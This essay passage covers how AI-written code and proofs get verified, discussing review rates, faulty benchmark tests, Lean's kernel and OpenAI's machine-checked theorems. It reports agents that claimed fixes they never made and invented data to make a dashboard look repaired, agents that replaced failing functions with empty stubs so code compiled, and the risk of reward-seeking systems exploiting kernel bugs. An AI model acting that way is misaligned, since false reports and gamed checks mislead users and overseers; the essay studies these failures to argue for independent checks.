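The amount of code that goes in without human review has grown more than the percentages show, because the company's total volume of changes also rose to 3.1 times what it was, partly because more people were making them. For every 100 changes the company made before, 11 went in without human review. It now makes 310 in the same period, and about 99 go in that way, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on more changes than before (about 65, up from 39), but they couldn't keep up.

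The available measures don't show a collapse in quality. The share of changes that programmers later undid fell slightly. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim no more than that, since nobody undoes a change until somebody notices that it is faulty. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all changes rose 1.8 times, and the researchers can't tell how many of those fixes repaired old code rather than code that AI had just written. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

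This company paid for unlimited AI tools and had volunteered its data, so other companies may do worse. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI were accepted without explicit review. Oddly, contributors with little standing in a project got approval faster and with less scrutiny than its core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 collections of code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show traces of AI, but this gap vanished when the analysis controlled for who contributed the changes, so a few prolific contributors probably explain it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people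 who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. People reviewed only about half of those contributors' changes even in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of agents.

### Wrong tests and false reports

A program can pass a test because the test is wrong. Suppose a test requires the exact words "file not found". A correct program that displays "no such file" will fail, and an agent that keeps working until the test passes will change the wording, perhaps breaking something that relied on the original.

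Tests that reject correct solutions are common enough to have spoiled a well-known benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems with tests that check whether a model has solved them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems where they expected trouble, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty. People had screened these problems beforehand, which is more than most companies do with their own tests.

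Bun's million comparisons also can't support a bound like the 3/*n* rule's, because programmers chose the cases rather than drawing them at random from what users do. More tests could not cover every path through a program of that size either, as Symons and Horner's argument about large software implies.

A more basic problem arises when an agent reports a check it never ran or work it never finished. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study of nearly 700 incidents that users had described on the social network X over six months. According to Common Dreams (2026), some agents claimed to have fixed code that they had not. One agent repeatedly reported that it had repaired a company's dashboard, and it invented data that made the dashboard appear to work.

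The researchers call such behaviour "scheming" and found it nearly five times as often at the end of the period as at the start. A count of complaints on X can't show how often agents do this, and it would rise anyway as more people used agents and heard about the problem. Nor can a screenshot show whether an agent intends to deceive. Either way, the person who asked for the repair has a false report and can't tell from its wording that it is false.

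Sumner ran into a milder version of this problem. When he told agents to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds, and the later tests would have exposed many of them, because an empty function seldom returns the expected answer.

A user can run the tests herself, or have a separate system run them and send her the output, rather than rely on the agent to report the results. The agent should not be able to edit the tests, or the user should at least review any changes it makes to them. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted any tests during the translation. If someone had, his claim that Bun passed would mean little.

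### A check covers one version

Even an honest report of a real check can mislead if the work has changed since. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) give the example of Oma, who is renewing her passport with the help of an AI agent. The agent checks her draft form and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still in the text the agent works from, and it is still true of the earlier draft, but it is no reason to submit the new one.

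Alglave and Cousot therefore separate whether a claim is well supported from whether a system may act on it now. To submit the form, the agent needs both current evidence about this draft and Oma's permission to submit it. Her permission lapses in the same way as the check, because she approved a different draft.

The paper also proves that if a safeguard can't tell two situations apart, and an action would be wrong in one of them, it must refuse the action in both. Suppose the agent can see that Oma saved the form again but not what she changed. She may only have removed a stray space, but the agent still has to run the check again because she may have deleted her date of birth. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on somebody else to supply the passport rules. If those are wrong or out of date, the check can give the wrong result even when the agent checks the right draft.

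This applies to code too. If a colleague approves a change on Monday and an agent rewrites two lines of it on Tuesday, the approval covers only Monday's version. People often let this pass because two lines seem too few to matter, but even a single number can matter, as Bun's placeholder of 64 did. Computers can repeat a million test comparisons after every edit, while nobody will spend another year rereading a million lines. Automatic checks may therefore be the only ones that stay up to date for code that agents constantly rewrite.

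### The proof that nobody could survey

The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976. In outline, they supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They showed, largely by hand, that such a map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement on the list, that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend that colouring to the original. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

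In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, which means reading it through and seeing that each step follows. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on an experiment, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, and that calling this a proof changed the meaning of the word.

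Paul Teller replied the following year that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. This seems right, since a valid argument stays valid even if it is too long to read in a lifetime. But Tymoczko's practical worry remains, because a proof that nobody can check doesn't help anyone find out whether the theorem is true.

Proofs written by people can also be too long for anyone to read. The original classification of finite simple groups, a central result of algebra, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and few people if any have read it all. In the four colour proof, the part checked by hand was not obviously more reliable than the part checked by computer. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40 per cent of the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand and found a significant error, which they later repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier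 completed a version that a computer could check in full, including the parts that people had written.

### How a proof assistant works

Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq. Proof assistants are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. Many mathematicians and AI companies now use another, Lean. A very simple theorem can show how Lean works.

Define the whole numbers by starting from 0 and taking the next number again and again, and write S(*n*) for the number after *n*. Two rules define addition:

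- *n* + 0 = *n*
- *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*)

The theorem is that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*. The rules don't state this directly, because the first one covers only a zero on the right. Lean would handle it as follows:

1. A person, or an AI system, writes the theorem in Lean's language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. The person or the AI supplies a proof, or a command that searches for one.
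3. Lean expands this into a complete proof with nothing left out. The case of zero is 0 + 0 = 0, by the first rule. Next, assume that 0 + *n* = *n* for some number *n*. Then 0 + S(*n*) = S(0 + *n*) by the second rule, and this equals S(*n*) by the assumption. So the theorem holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. By the principle of induction, it holds for all of them.
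4. A small program called the kernel goes through the expanded proof. It accepts the proof only if each step follows one of the permitted rules and the last line is exactly the theorem from step 1.

Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an item of that type, so its kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a programmer hasn't added a number to a name.

The last step makes this arrangement safe. The search in step 2 can use a language model that hallucinates nine times out of ten, because the kernel rejects bad proofs. Only the kernel has to be right, and experts can read its several thousand lines of code. This largely answers Tymoczko's worry, because people can survey the program that checks a hard theorem's expanded proof, even though nobody can survey the proof itself. They may still not understand why the theorem is true, which is a loss for mathematicians but matters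 less to someone who only needs the result.

### What people still have to judge

A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement someone intended. Suppose a programmer proves that her sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list also satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. She should have also required the output to contain the same items as the input.

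A formal theorem that uses subtraction can look the same as a textbook formula but mean something different. Lean, for example, defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with whole numbers from 0 upwards, and it defines division by zero as 0. These conventions are convenient and do no harm to anyone who remembers them. The risk of a mismatch is greater when one AI system writes the theorem in English, the formal version and the proof. A person has to read the formal statement, along with any new definitions it uses, and compare it with the English. This takes knowledge of the field, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

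The reader also has to know what the proof assumed. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms behind any theorem. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a step and fill it in later. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for a set of OpenAI's proofs contained no "sorry", and took this to mean that every step was verified. The absence of "sorry" is a good sign but not quite enough, because an author could also declare the missing step to be a new axiom, which the list of axioms would reveal.

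Finally, the kernel could be faulty. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a public list of critical bugs, some of which allowed a user to prove a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers have also fixed a few faults in their kernel. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such a fault by accident. An AI system that makes millions of attempts and gets a reward whenever the kernel accepts one is more likely to hit one, just as Sumner's agents found that empty functions compile. The remedy is to check the finished proof with a second, independently written kernel. Lean has at least two of these.

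### Samples and guarantees

Tests check a sample of what a program does, while a formal proof covers every case included in the statement it proves. Testing the addition theorem on the first million numbers would confirm only those million cases, but the two-case proof covers every number. For the Pentium, the statement to prove would be that the chip returns the correctly rounded quotient for every pair of numbers. There are about 2^128 pairs of 64-bit patterns, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, but a proof can cover them together. In the 1990s Intel's rival AMD had researchers write a machine-checked proof that one of its processors divided correctly.

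| Check | What a pass covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's tests | The cases in the tests, for the version tested | All other cases, and errors in the tests |
| Rust's compiler | Certain memory errors, in all code outside blocks marked "unsafe" | Those blocks (about 4% of Bun's Rust code), and whether the program does the right thing |
| Lean's kernel | Every case covered by the formal statement | Whether that statement is the intended one |

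Software companies could prove more of their code correct than they do, especially now that AI can write the proofs. The division statement fits on one line because everybody agrees what division is, but a full statement of what Bun should do would have to describe thousands of features, many of which exist to match the behavior of a rival program, Node.js. Somebody would have to write that description and somebody else check it, and it might be nearly as long as Bun. A proof also assumes that the compiler and the processor work correctly. For most software, then, it makes sense to prove the few properties that can be stated briefly and would cause serious harm if they failed, such as that no customer can read another's records, and to test the rest.

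### OpenAI's theorems

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. The proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so a specialist had to read every line.

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems and published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions and takes responsibility for their correctness. Mathematicians can hold OpenAI to that commitment, which is more than it gives ChatGPT users, who must evaluate answers themselves. By September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) was reporting advances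 from Anthropic and Google as well.

Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had given the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but not the number of problems it had tried without success. That number doesn't matter for a proof that has passed the kernel and whose statement is right, but it matters a great deal for proofs that only people have checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries 1,000 problems, solves 100 and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the others. Even if expert readers catch 95 per cent of the wrong proofs, they accept the other 45, which make up nearly a third of the 145 accepted proofs.

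The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, again from an unreleased model, present this difficulty. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that the results without them could contain errors. Reading even one paper can take a specialist weeks. At one week each, a single reader would need about 14 years to read them all, so independent confirmation will be slow and will probably start with the most famous problems.

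A mathematician who wants to build on one of these results should therefore first check whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, she can compare the formal statement with the one in the manuscript, list the axioms and run the proof through a second kernel, perhaps in an afternoon. If the statement matches, she can reasonably rely on the theorem without reading the proof. If there is no Lean proof, she has a promising argument from a source with an unknown error rate. She could reasonably spend a month exploring what would follow from it, but she shouldn't publish a theorem that depends on it until somebody has read it through or formalised it.
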